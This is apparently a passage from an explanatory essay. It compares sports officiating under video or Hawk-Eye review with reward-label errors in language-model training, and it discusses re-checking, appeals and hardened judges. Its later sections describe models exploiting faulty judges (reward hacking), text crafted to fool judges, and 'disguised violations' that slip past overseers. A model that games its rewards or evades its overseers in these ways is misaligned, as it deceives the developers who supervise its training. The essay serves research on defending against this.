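Almog and colleagues compared 109 matches from 2005 and 2006, when Hawk-Eye tracked the ball but players could not challenge calls, with 589 matches from 2006 to 2008, when they could. According to the November 2026 version of the study, officials became more likely to call the closest balls in. For balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the rate of wrong "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points from about 25%. For balls up to 20 mm inside it, the rate of wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 percentage points.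 For the player who hit the ball, missed penalties became more common and false penalties less common.

Both estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly zero to a rise of 16.3 points for the first, and from a fall of 11.4 points to a rise of 4.0 for the second. The evidence for the combined pattern is stronger. Wrong "out" calls also fell by 7.7 points on balls 20 to 40 mm inside the line, and the change just outside the line exceeded the average change over the first 40 mm inside it by 14.5 points (p = 0.034).

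Overall accuracy did not clearly change. On balls within 100 mm of the line, officials' error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with review (standard error 0.8), a relative drop of about 8%. Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires' Calls?* (2024) gave the same 8% figure, from an earlier draft, when it reported that umpires had become more accurate.

The average combines changes in opposite directions. Errors fell by about 2 points on balls 20 to 100 mm from the line, for both serves and other shots, which is consistent with officials paying more attention. But errors rose by 7.3 points on serves within 20 mm of the line. Officials already watched serves closely and probably could not see the closest ones any better, so calling more of them "in" may have added more mistakes than it removed.

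Tournaments did not get review at random, and nearly all the matches without it were played before the matches with it. The data also don't identify the officials, so the researchers could not compare the same officials' calls with and without review. A leading tennis official of the time told them that training had not changed and that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in. But when they compared only tournaments that appear in both periods, the 14.5-point difference shrank to 10.2 points and could have been due to chance (p = 0.152).

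### How officials react to a reversal

Comparing calls within a single match provides a separate test, since the tournament and the officiating crew stay the same. Officials called fewer of the later close balls in after Hawk-Eye reversed a wrong "in" call, and more of them in after it reversed a wrong "out" call. The reaction to a reversed "out" call was stronger, by 8.9 points for each additional reversal.

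Merely facing a challenge does not seem to explain why officials shift their calls after a reversal. They moved 11.5 points further toward "in" after a reversed "out" call than after an upheld one. After a reversed "in" call, they moved 6.7 points further toward "out" than after an upheld one, though this estimate is less certain. Players choose when to challenge, so these comparisons only suggest that the reversals caused the shift.

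The likelihood of a reversal can't explain why officials leaned toward "in". On balls within 100 mm of the line, challenges corrected 33.8% of wrong "in" calls and 21.6% of wrong "out" calls, so an official who wanted only to avoid reversals would have called more balls out. An official who cared only about reversals would have reason to lean toward "in" only if a reversed "out" were at least about 1.6 times as unpleasant as a reversed "in". The awkward ruling on whether to replay the point could make a reversed "out" that unpleasant, but the study did not measure how officials felt about either mistake.

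### What the shift is worth

A tennis tournament deciding whether to buy a review system might estimate its value by applying the correction rates to the mistakes officials make now. Almog and colleagues show how far this can mislead if officials change their calls once the system arrives. For each kind of mistake, let E₀ be the share of all calls that officials get wrong without review, and E₁ the share they get wrong with it. Review corrects a fraction η of the mistakes. Each mistake left standing costs w, and each corrected one costs k to put right. The saving per call, before paying for the system, is:

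saving = Σ [E₀w − E₁((1 − η)w + ηk)]

The sum covers wrong "in" and wrong "out" calls. The simpler estimate assumes that first calls stay the same, so it uses E₀ in both places. The table shows both versions for balls within 100 mm of the line.

| Per 100 close calls | No review | Review, if first calls stayed the same | Review, with first calls as observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong "in" first calls | 5.61 | 5.61 | 6.19 |
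| Wrong "out" first calls | 8.28 | 8.28 | 6.27 |
| Corrections | 0 | 3.68 | 3.45 |
| Wrong "in" calls left | 5.61 | 3.71 | 4.10 |
| Wrong "out" calls left | 8.28 | 6.49 | 4.92 |
| All errors left | 13.88 | 10.20 | 9.02 |

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad and corrections have no downside, the value of review is the number of errors it removes. The simpler estimate puts this at 3.68 per 100 calls, but the true reduction is 4.86. Review is therefore about 32% more valuable than estimated, even though it makes fewer corrections.

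This result assumes that wrong "in" calls and wrong "out" calls are equally harmful. Compared with the simpler estimate, the observed calls leave 0.39 more wrong "in" calls and 1.57 fewer wrong "out" calls. If a wrong "in" call is more than about four times as harmful as a wrong "out" call, review is worth less than the simpler estimate suggests.

The choice of estimate can change a tournament's decision to buy. Hawk-Eye cost up to $50,000 per court for a week in 2007, and Almog and colleagues assume about 625 close calls in that time. If a wrong "out" costs a tournament $400 and a wrong "in" costs $4,000, the system pays for itself under the simpler estimate but not under the fuller one.

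The 32% figure is calculated from raw error rates. Part of it comes from the fall in officials' total mistakes, which was not statistically clear once the researchers controlled for differences between matches. The figure is therefore better read as an illustration than as a measurement.

### Baseball's move toward the automated zone

In baseball, review coincided with a shift in the opposite direction, with umpires calling fewer strikes on pitches outside the zone. Lee and colleagues found that in 2026 umpires' strike zone shrank toward the automated one by more than the trend since 2015 predicted, especially at the bottom and outside edges. Umpires called a strike on 25% of close four-seam fastballs that missed the zone, down from 42% in earlier seasons. The share of close four-seam fastballs in the zone that they called balls stayed at 15%. J for these pitches rose from 0.43 to 0.60.

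Much of the gain must have come from a shift in umpires' criterion, because their sensitivity only continued its earlier trend. The shift also led to more missed strikes on some pitches. For changeups, a slower pitch, umpires called 18% of real strikes balls, up from 13%.

The challenge system began at the same time as a new official strike zone, so umpires may have been following the new definition rather than trying to avoid reversals. Players' challenges also suggest this. The catcher's side, which challenges called balls, challenged a larger share of clearly wrong calls than batters did, and the Associated Press reported that catchers succeeded far more often. An umpire who only wanted to avoid reversals would therefore have called more strikes, but umpires called fewer on pitches outside the zone.

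Fear of reversal could still matter within a game. If one team has run out of challenges, for example, only the other can get a call reversed. Almog and colleagues cite *Avoiding Being Caught* (Michopoulos, Newberry and colleagues, 2026) as showing that uneven challenge pressure can shift umpires' thresholds during a game.

Individual reversals had a short-lived effect. Lee and colleagues compared calls after a reversal with calls after a challenge that upheld the umpire. When the system changed a ball to a strike, the umpire's strike zone grew for the rest of that game (p = 0.014). When it changed a strike to a ball, the zone seemed to shrink, but this could have been chance (p = 0.145). The changes appeared mainly at the edge where the umpire had made the mistake. Neither change was detectable at the start of the umpire's next game, although the estimates are too rough to rule out a small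 lasting effect.

### Biases under review

Umpires remained reluctant to make the call that would end a batter's turn. Stanford Magazine's *Do We Shy Away From Pivotal Calls?* (2014) describes an analysis of more than a million pitches, which found that once a batter had two strikes, the chance of a called third strike fell by up to 19 percentage points at the corners of the strike zone. Lee and colleagues found that the zone still varied with the count in the same way in 2026.

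Umpires' strike zone shrank at every count, which can reduce errors at one count and add them at another. With three balls and no strikes, umpires had been calling strikes well outside the automated zone, so a smaller zone brought them closer to it. With two strikes and no balls, their zone was already tight, so shrinking it further can lead them to call more real strikes as balls.

Umpires' favoritism toward All-Stars shrank under the challenge system, clearly for batters and less certainly for pitchers. The University of Michigan Alumni Association's *Batter Up, Bias Down* (2026) reports that South Korea's fully automated calls also curbed favoritism toward star hitters, but umpires no longer decide those calls.

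In football, the best-known bias is toward the home team, and it is unclear whether VAR has reduced it. Gasparetto and Loktionov compared three seasons of Brazil's top division before VAR with three seasons after. This table shows the averages per match.

| | Home, before VAR | Visitors, before VAR | Home, with VAR | Visitors, with VAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow cards | 2.16 | 2.55 | 2.24 | 2.30 |
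| Red cards | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Penalty kicks | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The gap in yellow cards fell from 0.39 to 0.06 per match, but VAR does not review most yellow cards. The gaps did not shrink for penalty kicks and direct red cards, which VAR does review.

Empty stadiums may explain this better than VAR. The pandemic kept spectators out for almost one and a half of the three later seasons, removing the crowd noise that seems to sway referees. Gasparetto and Loktionov could not separate the two effects. They also cite a German study in which VAR reduced the home team's advantage but left referee bias unchanged.

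### Referees after a VAR intervention

A VAR intervention may also affect decisions that VAR cannot review. Samuel, Galily and colleagues (2024), in *Football referees issue more yellow cards following VAR interventions*, examined 94 matches in Israel's top division in which a VAR sent the referee to the monitor over a possible penalty. Referees showed 0.04 yellow cards per minute before the intervention and 0.08 after it. They called slightly fewer fouls after the intervention, 0.20 per minute compared with 0.23 before, so the extra cards did not come from calling more fouls.

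Samuel and colleagues suggest that referees used cards to regain control of the match after VAR had publicly questioned their judgment. However, referees normally show more cards as a match goes on, and the study had no comparison matches without an intervention. The researchers tried to address this by analyzing interventions in each half separately, but even within a half, the period after an intervention is later than the period before it.

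In the German league figures they cite, referees showed 606 yellow cards in the first 15 minutes of 1,836 matches and 1,505 in the last 15. At those rates, even without an intervention, cards per minute would be about a third higher after half-time than before it, and more than twice as high after the 15th minute as before it. This usual rise could therefore explain much of the increase in cards after early interventions, but less of it after late ones. Players may also lose their tempers after a disputed penalty, or commit more cynical fouls if the decision changes the score.

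### When umpires lean on the machine

The strongest evidence that technology can weaken an official's judgment comes from a system that helped umpires make the call, rather than reviewing it afterwards. *Essays on Human Capital* (Cho, 2024) uses data from more than 62,000 professional baseball games between 2017 and 2023. Some minor-league umpires worked with an automated ball-strike system and later returned to calling pitches unaided.

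Umpires' accuracy rose by 6.4 percentage points with the system's help but fell 2.0 points below its original level when they worked without it. That loss is about as large as the gap between a median umpire and one near the bottom of the ranking. The most skilled umpires lost 4.7 points. After a full season with the system, umpires were 3.6 points below their original level in their first game without it and still 1.0 point below at the end of the season.

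Lack of practice seems to explain only part of this. When the pandemic canceled the 2020 minor-league season, umpires who missed it returned only 0.8 points less accurate, compared with major-league umpires who had worked a shortened season. Cho suggests that the technology may also have reduced umpires' incentive to practice.

Under a challenge system, officials still judge every ball, so they keep practicing. Neither the tennis study nor the baseball study found that officials became worse overall. However, the tennis data cover only the first three years of review, and the baseball data cover less than one full season, so a slow loss of skill could appear later.

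### The errors that reach a learner

A learner responds to the call that stands after any correction. Suppose the overseer misses a share m₀ of some unacceptable behavior without review and a share m₁ with it, and review corrects a share c of those misses. Review then makes the behavior pay more often if:

m₁(1 − c) > m₀

For tennis balls up to 20 mm outside the line, m₀ was about 25% and m₁ about 33.5% in the raw data. Challenges therefore had to correct at least a quarter of the wrong "in" calls to keep these shots from being called in more often than before. They corrected 33.8% of such mistakes within 100 mm of the line, so they probably met that threshold on average. After corrections, the missed-penalty rate over that wider range fell from 12.4% to 8.8%, and the false-penalty rate fell from 15.1% to 9.2%.

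Review can reduce errors overall but increase them on a kind of shot that opponents rarely challenge. If opponents caught only 10% of the wrong "in" calls on a particular kind of serve that landed just long, about 30% of those serves would still count as good, compared with 25% before review. A server who could hit that serve at will would have more reason to use it. The risk is greatest when the official leans toward accepting the same behavior that challengers fail to notice.

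Tennis players do not appear to have taken advantage of the officials' shift. Almog and colleagues found that shots landed about as close to the lines as before, with 0.69% of bounces within 20 mm under review and 0.78% without it. Even professionals probably can't aim that precisely. By contrast, a language model that learns a phrase its overseer tends to accept can repeat it exactly in every answer.

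## Re-checking penalties in training without slowing it too much

The developer can re-check a label before the model learns from it, afterward, or only in a sample of cases, so training doesn't have to stop for every review the way a football match does when officials review a call.

Re-checking a penalty before the update keeps a mistake out of the model but delays the update. In GRPO, changing one score alters the advantage of every answer in the group, so the whole group has to wait for the slowest check. The delay hardly matters if a small model does the check in a fraction of a second. If a person needs ten minutes, expensive chips could sit idle. The developer can avoid this by collecting answers well in advance, but those answers will then come from an older version of the model than the one being updated.

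Checking a penalty after the update doesn't delay training, but by then the model has already changed. The developer can return to an earlier saved copy and lose the training since then, or correct the label and hope that later updates undo the damage. Waiting is risky when a model quickly finds an error it can exploit. Gupta and Joshi report that in the runs that collapsed into empty answers, the habit took hold within about 170 updates. A late check can still help a developer decide whether to keep a model. In another study they describe, an auditing agent flagged all six runs in which a model had exploited its judge.

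Reviewing a 10% sample takes a tenth as much work as a full review and corrects about a tenth of the mistakes. The developer can also use the sample to estimate how often the other labels are wrong.

Some errors are easiest to fix before training starts. In one programming data set, auditors examined 16 answers per task to predict where weak tests would reward wrong code. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the falsely rewarded code. Auditing before training adds no time to the training itself, but it catches only the errors that auditors look for.

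### A second check for rejected answers

Rule-based checkers for mathematics rarely accept a wrong answer, so a developer can save time by re-checking only the answers they reject. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 226,000 answers that a widely used checker had rejected and asked two large language models to judge them. Both models judged 38.5% of the answers correct. The researchers read 200 of these and agreed with the models on all but one. Many of the false penalties arose from ordinary words in the answers. In one case, the answer key had "Any odd number of participants" and the rejected answer was "odd".

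These errors made many questions useless early in training. The checker found no correct answer to about half of the questions, while the language models found none to only 35%. On the roughly 15% where they disagreed, the model being trained had written at least one correct answer, but the checker scored every answer 0, so the model learned nothing from them.

Large models would be too slow and expensive to consult throughout training, so Xu and colleagues trained a small one, TinyV, to compare the final answer with the answer key and output "True" or "False". It runs only when the rule-based checker rejects an answer, and it added 6% to the time per update. Average accuracy on four tests rose from 51.8% to 54.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.2% to 60.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A version of TinyV that wrote out its reasoning first did about as well, but training took 53.73 hours instead of 18.71.

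Most of the improvement came from one test. The researchers had chosen its 250 questions because the rule-based checker had wrongly rejected answers to them. On the other three tests, the average gain was 0.2 points for the first model and 1.6 for the second. The rule-based checker also graded those three tests, so it may have rejected some correct answers from the models trained with TinyV. The checker had also made mistakes on the training questions. A developer with simpler questions would probably benefit less.

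A second check of rejections can reduce false penalties, but it can only add missed ones. Suppose the first checker has a false-penalty rate f and a missed-penalty rate m. The second checker wrongly upholds a share u of the false penalties and wrongly accepts a share a of the bad answers it sees. Together, their error rates are:

false-penalty rate = f × u

missed-penalty rate = m + (1 − m) × a

Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. If that judge re-checked the checker's rejections with the same error rates, false penalties would fall to 1.7%, but missed penalties would rise from zero to 33.6%, and J would drop from 0.90 to 0.65. TinyV probably does much better because Xu and colleagues trained it for this task,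 but they did not report how often it accepts wrong answers.

### Correcting the average instead of each call

A developer who knows the error rates can adjust the rewards without finding out which calls were wrong. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, proposed two ways to do this. The first inverts the effect of random errors:

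corrected reward = (observed reward − missed-penalty rate) / J

For the earlier overseer, which wrongly penalizes 10% of good answers and misses 30% of bad ones, the correction changes a reward of 1 to 1.17 and a reward of 0 to −0.5. Good answers then average 1 and bad answers average 0, as they would with a perfect overseer. But dividing by a small J also magnifies the noise in individual rewards. In GRPO, the developer has to apply the correction after comparing the answers in a group, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation would cancel any correction made earlier.

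The second method needs only the false-penalty rate f. For example, it can weight accepted answers by f and rejected answers by f − 1. With the same overseer, correct answers then have an average weight of zero and wrong ones −0.6. The update makes wrong answers less likely, which makes correct ones more likely.

To estimate f during training, Cai and colleagues had a small language model re-check some of the rule-based checker's rejections, a method they call an appeal mechanism. According to Gupta and Joshi, re-checking about 10% of rejections is enough. Suppose the checker accepts 400 answers, all correct, and rejects 600. If 15 of 60 sampled rejected answers are correct, about 150 of the 600 probably are, which puts f at 150/550, or 27%. With only 60 checks, f could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 35%, so it makes sense to combine samples from several updates.

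When the researchers added false penalties that depended on an answer's format, the second method scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without correction. With the errors that real checkers make, the gain was 1.2 to 2.8 points. El Mansouri and colleagues used error rates from a set of labeled examples to make a similar correction for reward models, which improved results by up to 6.7 points.

These methods correct the size of the learning signal more than its direction. Egashira and colleagues say the correction by Cai and colleagues amounts to a change in the learning rate, as we would expect if random errors only weaken the signal. No one has tested either method against an error that the model can exploit.

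If the signal is merely weaker, a developer might try to compensate with more computing power. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this on grade-school mathematics by adding errors to the rewards of two small Qwen models and having them write more answers per question. Even with much more computation, the gap in accuracy caused by the errors persisted. This suggests that extra computation is a poor substitute for better labels, although other uses of it, such as longer training, might have worked better.

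### Correct verdicts at intervals

Egashira and colleagues tried to counter the errors they had planted in their arithmetic checker by using a faultless checker for a whole update at regular intervals. When they did this in one of every 10 updates, models that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed. With the "python" trigger, however, the model still collapsed, only slightly more slowly, and preventing this required the faultless checker in every second update.

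The remedy usually did not remove the habit that earned the false rewards. The models learned to combine it with correct arithmetic, and the faulty checker ended up accepting almost every wrong answer. After that, only updates based on correct verdicts taught arithmetic, which explains the delay. This result is good enough if the habit is harmless, like writing "Certainly", but not if the habit is itself the problem.

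The slowdown depends on how long a correct verdict takes. If it takes 20 times as long as a quick one, using it in every tenth update roughly triples the total checking time, and using it in every second update increases that time about tenfold.

Spreading the correct verdicts across all updates might take less time. Qwen recovered from the "python" error when the trigger worked only 80% of the time. A reviewer who re-checked a random 20% of accepted answers would make the trigger fail at the same rate. Nobody has compared the two schedules, and the recovery result comes from a single model.

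### Choosing which labels to check

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, tested whether a small number of correct labels helps more when the developer chooses carefully where to use them. The model graded its own answers to each mathematics question by treating the most common one in a group as correct, unless the researchers supplied the true label. They had enough true labels for 20% of the questions.

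To decide which mistakes matter most, they compared the advantages under the true label with those under the majority vote:

gap = √ Σ (true advantage − voted advantage)²

Suppose four of eight answers agree on a wrong result, three are correct and one is wrong in another way. The vote rewards the four and penalizes the three correct answers, so the gap between the vote's advantages and the true ones is 5.3, close to the maximum of 5.7. If no answer is correct, the true advantages are all zero and the gap is only 2.8. The first case does more harm because it teaches the model to abandon a correct answer it can already produce.

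Wang and colleagues trained two small classifiers to predict the gap, which can't be calculated without the true label. Their inputs included the model's internal states, the lengths of its answers and how the votes split. The first classifier picked out questions where the vote was probably right, and training kept those votes. The second estimated the gap for the rest. The researchers supplied true labels where the estimate was highest and dropped the remaining questions. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

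| Labels used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| True labels for a random 20%, votes for the rest | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| True labels where the actual gap was largest, votes for the rest | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| True labels where the predicted gap was largest, doubtful questions dropped | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
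| True labels for every question | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Random labels were almost worthless here, probably because the wrong votes on the other questions still misled the models. Targeting helped the two larger models, but much of the full method's advantage came from discarding doubtful votes. It beat even perfect targeting, which kept them. Discarding a label that is probably wrong can therefore be as useful as paying to correct one, and it costs nothing. Dropping questions also saved time by cutting the method's computation by about a fifth.

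The errors in this experiment came from a model's mistaken beliefs, which a hurried referee or rater might not share. With human labels, a developer would need other signs that a label is doubtful, such as disagreement between raters.

### Stronger and hardened judges

A more accurate judge reduces the need for review, but the improvement in training can be small. Gupta and Joshi describe a model-based checker that was far more accurate than a rule-based one on fixed answers but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. Another system, which used a model only after a rule-based check, gained 2.3 points but increased training time by 25.7%. Judge size made more difference in coding experiments by Plesner and colleagues, where training reached a best score of 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one.

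Developers can also train a judge to resist particular tricks, which is called hardening. *AdvJudge-Zero* searched for short pieces of text that made a judge accept wrong answers, then trained the judge to reject them. The average number of false rewards during a training run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight collapses seen with the original judges happened again. But a new search found other pieces of text that fooled the hardened judges 9 to 31% of the time. The experiment used one pairing of model and judge, and a stronger learner might have found these weaknesses by itself.

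Limiting when a fallible judge's scores affect the reward may also help. In one study in the survey, a model that scored individual reasoning steps was exploited when its scores were the whole reward. The exploitation stopped when the researchers used the scores only on questions where every answer had failed the ordinary check.

### Help for human raters

Second opinions are an inefficient way to catch a hurried rater's random mistakes. Suppose raters err on 27% of cases, like the hurried referee in the drift-diffusion example, and their errors are independent. If two raters judge each case and a third breaks ties, the error rate falls to 18% and J rises from 0.46 to 0.64, but each case takes 2.4 judgments on average. By the 1/J² rule, the learner needs about half as many cases but 23% more judgments in total, so single ratings of new cases would be a better use of the raters' time.

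Second opinions are more useful when new cases are scarce, or when the second rater doesn't share the first one's blind spots. Model judges often have the same blind spots. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models made such similar mistakes that their combined votes were worth about two independent ones.

Another option is to have a model point out possible problems before a person decides. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticize code. The model found more bugs than paid human reviewers, including hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had rated flawless. It also reported some bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic found about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

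Suggested answers are riskier than criticism, and they may not save time. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 people to label the themes in quotations from community discussions. On one set, people without help averaged 54.3 seconds per quotation, while those who saw a model's suggestions averaged 66.2 to 91.1 seconds, depending on the model and the display. The second group also had to answer one extra question, which may account for the difference, but there was no sign that the suggestions made them faster.

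The suggestions did change the labels. Majority votes by people who had not seen GPT-4's labels matched 40% of them, while votes by people who had seen them matched 81 to 87%. When Schroeder and colleagues used the assisted votes as the correct answers, GPT-4's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 even though its labels had not changed. The themes were open to interpretation, so the model may sometimes have been right, but raters who rely on a model this heavily are a poor independent check on it.

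Asking reviewers to compare two outputs instead of scoring each one can save more time. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers evaluate legal work that a model had written at three intended levels of quality. Scoring one piece against a rubric, a detailed list of criteria, took a median of 4.73 minutes, while choosing the better of two pieces took 1.92 minutes. The lawyers chose the piece of higher intended quality in 66.9% of comparisons, while that piece got the higher rubric score 54.2% of the time.

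The better pieces also tended to be longer. The researchers had lawyers judge 300 more pairs, edited to reverse which piece was longer, and estimated that about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length. Without that part, the lawyers would have chosen the better piece only about 56% of the time, barely more often than the rubrics. Yang and colleagues note that thorough legal work may have to be long, so this need not be a bias. But a model could easily learn to write longer answers, so a preference for length is the kind of error that training might exploit. The study did not train a model on either kind of judgment.

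Krishna, Hata and colleagues took the opposite approach in *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing* (2016), making people work so fast that they were bound to make mistakes. Workers watched a rapid stream of images and pressed a key when they saw the target object. They often reacted after the next images had appeared. Each worker saw the images in a different random order, so the researchers could use a statistical model of reaction times to infer which image had caused the key presses. The method was often about ten times as fast as ordinary majority voting.

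Random order keeps late reactions from always counting toward the same wrong images, so the errors average out. This works for things people can recognize at a glance, and the researchers also used it for short text, but no statistical model can detect an invented fact that none of the raters had time to look up.

### What appeals can fix, and what they miss

In the invented example with four kinds of behavior, disguised violations paid 0.55 under the hurried overseer. Suspicious-looking compliance, with a gain of 0.7 and a 40% chance of a penalty, paid only 0.30. Suppose the developer now sends every penalized case to a careful reviewer, who reverses a share c of those false penalties. Suspicious-looking compliance becomes the best choice if:

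0.7 − 0.4 × (1 − c) > 0.55

This requires c to be above 62.5%. The reviewer must also uphold the correct penalties. If the reviewer mistakenly lifts 20% of the penalties on disguised violations, the threshold rises to 75%. If the reviewer lifts 60% of them, no number of successful appeals is enough.

Appeals only review penalties, and a model in training has no opponent to challenge the violations that the overseer missed. The developer has to look for them by checking some of the cases that passed. The table shows the payoffs if the reviewer makes no mistakes on those cases and the agent receives the usual penalty of 1 for a violation found this way.

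| Behavior | No review | Appeals reverse 75% of false penalties | Reviewer checks 20% of passed cases | Appeals reverse 50%, reviewer checks 20% of passed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain compliance | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Compliance that looks suspicious | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Disguised violation | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Checking about 10% of passed cases would be enough to make honesty earn more reward than dishonesty, even without appeals. But the agent then learns plain compliance, because the more useful kind of compliance still draws too many false penalties. Combining checks with appeals makes the more useful kind earn the higher reward, even if appeals reverse only half of its false penalties.

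Appeals alone would also fail if the agent got better at disguising violations. If the overseer flagged only 5% of disguised violations instead of 25%, their average reward would be 0.75, while suspicious-looking compliance can never average more than 0.70, however many appeals succeed. The reviewer would then have to check at least 5% of the cases the overseer passed, in addition to the appeals.

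A developer who counted only corrected errors would probably cancel the checks on passed cases. With the agent's starting mix of behavior, the overseer penalizes 175 of 1,000 cases, and 94 of those penalties are false. The other 825 cases pass, including 19 violations. Reviewing every penalty takes 175 checks and can correct up to 94 mistakes. Reviewing 20% of the passed cases takes almost as many checks, 165, and finds about four violations.

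Human overseers may also react to being reviewed, as tennis officials apparently did. If only rejections lead to a review, a rater can avoid review by approving more. Suppose this lowered the chance of a penalty by ten percentage points for both disguised violations and suspicious-looking compliance. Appeals would then have to reverse 83% of the remaining false penalties, up from 62.5%. Reviewing some approvals too would give raters less reason to approve more.

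### Spending a fixed review budget

A developer with a limited number of reviewer hours could rank cases by a simple rule:

priority = chance of error × harm if the error stands / review time

The rule is based on reasoning and is not an established method. Disagreement between two checkers, or an unusually slow decision by a rater, can indicate a higher chance of error. Exploitable errors do the most harm. The rule includes review time because a reviewer could do ten one-minute checks instead of one ten-minute check.

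In the four-behavior example, 54% of penalties and 2.3% of passes are wrong. If both take equally long to review, checking a pass is worthwhile only if a missed violation does at least 23 times as much harm as a false penalty. The developer can't know the ratio of harms in advance, because it depends on whether the model learns to exploit the error. The estimated chance of error can also be badly wrong, as it would have been for the judge that accepted "Thought Process:".

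It therefore makes sense to set aside part of the budget for passed answers chosen at random and use ranking only for the rest. About 300 random checks give a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a habit that appears in 1% of passed answers, which would take 12 updates at 25 checks per update. For a habit that appears in 5%, 59 checks are enough, or about three updates. The reviewer also has to recognize the problem, so the random checks should go to someone with more time or better tools than the original overseer.

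Researchers have tested parts of this rule separately. TinyV focuses on the calls most likely to be wrong, and its slower version shows that extra checking time can bring little improvement. Wang and colleagues tested ranking labels by their harm to learning, but they measured the harm within a single update, not the risk that a model will repeat an exploit. The closest test of the random checks used a faultless checker periodically, which left the trigger in place.

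No published study appears to have combined all three factors or tried such a rule with human reviewers. Evidence on exploitable errors is especially limited. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defense against such errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.
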